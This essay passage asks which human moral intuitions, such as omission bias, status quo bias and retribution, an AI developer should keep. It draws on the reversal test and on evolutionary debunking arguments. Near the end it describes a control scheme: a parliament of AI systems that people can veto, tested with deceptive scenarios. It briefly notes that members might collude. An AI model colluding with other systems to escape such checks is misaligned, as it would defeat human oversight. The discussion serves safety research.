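Philosophers have presumably reflected on the distinction between killing and letting die more than most people. In a study that Demaree-Cotton cites, 56% of philosophers with a doctorate in ethics agreed that it is worse to save people by killing one person than by letting one die. The order in which they had read some related dilemmas did not affect how many agreed, but it did affect their verdicts on one of the dilemmas. The share who judged the action and the omission in that dilemma to be equally good or bad was 38% when the version with the harmful action came first and 17% when the omission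 came first.

Years of reflection had not led the philosophers to agree on the principle, and the order in which they saw the cases still affected their verdicts. So if a parent kept refusing, that would not prove she was right.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord's reversal test applies when people think that changing something in one direction would have bad consequences overall. If they think a change in the opposite direction would also be bad, they must explain why the present level is better than the levels just above and below it. Few possible levels are better than both of their neighbours, so holding both views without a good explanation suggests status quo bias.

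Their main example is a safe way to make everyone more intelligent. Most people who think that this would do more harm than good would presumably also oppose making everyone less intelligent. Bostrom and Ord consider four ways to defend the present level:

- Evolution may already have found the best level, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body.
- The transition may cost too much. The United States might have this reason not to adopt the metric system.
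- The possible losses may outweigh the possible gains.
- The change might benefit only people who would not otherwise exist, and some philosophers think that nobody has a duty to create better-off people.

They reject all four defences in the case of intelligence, but accept that such defences can work in other cases. For instance, making everyone four inches taller might not be worth the cost of replacing clothes and vehicles.

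They also propose a double reversal test, which takes these defences into account. Suppose a poison in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and people permanently raise it by the same amount to compensate. Years later, the poison begins to disappear, so intelligence will rise above its original level. If it would be wrong to add more poison to stop the rise, it would probably have been good to raise intelligence even without the poison.

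In the vaccination problem, a child's risk of death is 10 in 10,000 without the vaccine. A vaccine that kills 5 in 10,000 would halve that risk. A parent who refuses the vaccine would also object to anything that raised the risk to 15 in 10,000, yet she surely does not believe that 10 is the ideal risk for a child. Her refusal therefore cannot be based on the risk of death alone.

A person can welcome a lower risk but object to causing a death to achieve it. The reversal test does not address this objection, because Bostrom and Ord assess only the consequences of a change and leave open whether morality also limits how people may bring them about. They acknowledge that the difference between doing something and allowing it to happen might matter in the double reversal test too.

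The test could also identify the wrong bias. In *Status-quo and omission biases*, Ritov and Baron used scenarios in which something would change unless a person acted to prevent it. People still preferred not to act. A parent who refused the vaccine might therefore also do nothing to remove it if it were already in the water supply, even though leaving it there would change her child's risk.

### Whether the cause tracks anything relevant

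The fourth test is based on where a judgement comes from. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, illustrate it with a person who believes baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that someone gave her a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief may still be true by coincidence, but she no longer has a good reason to hold it. People who make debunking arguments apply the same reasoning to values. They claim that a certain process produced a value and that this process does not track the truth.

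Ritov and Baron explain vaccine refusal in a similar way. They think the reluctance comes from a rule that usually detects bad intentions and is therefore unreliable when intentions are the same. But many of the students' reasons concerned responsibility for the child's death. If responsibility matters in itself, the reluctance has a relevant cause.

Baron and Ritov's *Reference points and omission bias* adds some evidence that people think actions carry more responsibility than omissions. Participants always judged actions more harshly than omissions when these led to the worse outcome. The difference shrank or reversed for better outcomes, which might mean that people give actions more credit as well as more blame. This finding helps to explain the judgements, but it cannot show whether actions deserve more credit or blame.

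#### Local and global debunking

Local debunking arguments target particular values. Dale and Saad cite Joshua Greene, who argues that people have less justification for deontological values, which concern duties and rights, than for consequentialist values, which concern outcomes. His conclusion would make the distinction between doing and allowing harm harder to defend. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolutionary explanations undermine egoistic values but not impartial concern for everyone. Other philosophers have used such arguments against retribution and against favouring humans over other animals.

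Global arguments target all values of a certain kind, such as moral values. Richard Joyce argues that the capacity for moral judgement evolved because it helped people cooperate, so moral truths are not needed to explain what people value. Sharon Street argues that knowing such truths would not have helped human ancestors to reproduce, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had led people to them.

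Vavova explains in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* that these arguments typically target the view that some things are valuable whether or not anyone values them. Street concludes that moral facts depend on people's attitudes. On that view, an evolved value can still be sound. But its origin could matter if people would give the value up after learning where it came from, so this version of the fourth test partly depends on reflection.

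#### The objection that these arguments prove too much

Some philosophers object that debunking arguments would discredit too many beliefs. For example, natural selection easily explains why people think their own pain is bad. If that explanation were enough to discredit the belief, consequentialists would lose one of their main reasons for reducing suffering. An argument that debunks only some intuitions therefore needs a principled reason why evolution made beliefs about retribution unreliable but not beliefs about pain, and that reason will probably include a moral judgement.

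Dale and Saad note that it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up a large share of one's beliefs because of it. They also think the objection matters in practice for AI, because a system that had learned to reject favouritism towards humans as a product of tribalism might go on to reject warranted beliefs about the importance of friends and family.

Not everyone thinks an evolved origin is a problem. *Grounding value learning in evolutionary psychology* argues that evolution is the well-understood source of human values and that researchers can use it to study them. This could help a system predict what people care about, but it would not separate values from biases, because both can have evolved.

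#### A parliament of moral views

Dale and Saad think an AI system should err on the side of changing its values too little in response to debunking arguments, though they do not claim to know which of these arguments are sound. A wrong response could make almost any powerful system dangerous, but a correct one would not make a dangerous system safe.

One proposal is to give power to a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks instead of to a single system. The parliament could act only if a large share of its members agreed, and people could replace members or veto decisions. An argument that misled one member would then be less likely to change what the parliament did.

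In their example, developers train three copies of GPT-4 to respond as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. The researchers then give the copies invented evidence that evolution alone produced the belief that early death is bad. The three copies vote as a parliament on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget, and they are not told that the person is hypothetical. If even one member votes no, the parliament does nothing and passes the test.

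Copies of one model may share errors even when they are assigned different outlooks. Dale and Saad suggest that developers could also vary the members' design and training data. They recognise that members might collude if they can talk to each other, and that the approach suits only situations where waiting is fairly safe, which excludes motorway driving.

In the vaccination problem, if the deontologist refused to cause any deaths, a parliament that required unanimity would not vaccinate, and 10 children in every 10,000 would die instead of 5. Requiring unanimity makes inaction the default, which builds in something very like omission bias, so the parliament is not neutral about whether omission bias is an error.

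### The cost of a wrong decision

None of the four tests settles the contested cases, so a developer has to consider the harm that each possible mistake would do.

| Intuition | If the developer wrongly removes it | If the developer wrongly keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission bias | The system may harm one person to help others | People die of diseases that a less dangerous vaccine would have prevented |
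| Status quo bias | The system ignores the costs of change and people's attachment to what they have | The system defends bad arrangements because they already exist |
| Insensitivity to numbers | The system puts a price on things that people refuse to trade | Money that could have helped many people helps only a few |
| Loss aversion | The system takes things from people whenever it can give them something slightly better | Companies can influence customers by calling the same price difference a discount or a surcharge |
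| Favouring those close to us | The system treats a parent's special concern for her child as a mistake | The system neglects strangers and animals |
| Retribution | The system may see nothing wrong with punishing an innocent person to deter others | People suffer punishments that help nobody |

Ritov and Baron give a real example of the harm omission bias can do. By their figures, the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus caused one permanent neurological injury per 310,000 doses, far less harm than whooping cough alone had once done to infants. In 1987, its only American manufacturer set aside 70% of the price to cover legal claims. The law held companies liable for harm from the vaccines they sold but not for harm from failing to develop new ones.

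Removing the intuition that killing is worse than letting die could do more damage in a system with wide powers. A medical system without this intuition might approve killing one patient to provide organs for five. Developers can reduce this risk by correcting a narrower error. They could teach a system that a vaccine is worth accepting when it lowers the recipient's risk, without teaching it that people may kill one person whenever doing so saves more.

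Developers could also treat the parts of retribution separately. They could design a system to give no weight to punishment that benefits nobody but keep the rule against punishing the innocent. For loss aversion, they could have it ignore whether a price difference is called a "discount" or a "surcharge" but still give weight to someone's attachment to her home.

When a developer cannot separate the bias in an intuition from the value, Dale and Saad's reasoning supports keeping the intuition for now, provided that people can still correct the system later. This is sensible if a wrong change could be permanent, but people may die or go without help while the developer waits for better evidence.

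The right choice may also depend on what the system is for. Dale and Saad suggest that a personal assistant whose decisions affect only its user may follow that user's preferences, whereas a system that could shape humanity's future should not depend on any one person's wishes. Similarly, a parent's assistant may favour her child when helping her choose a school, but a hospital system that allocates organs should not favour its developers' children.
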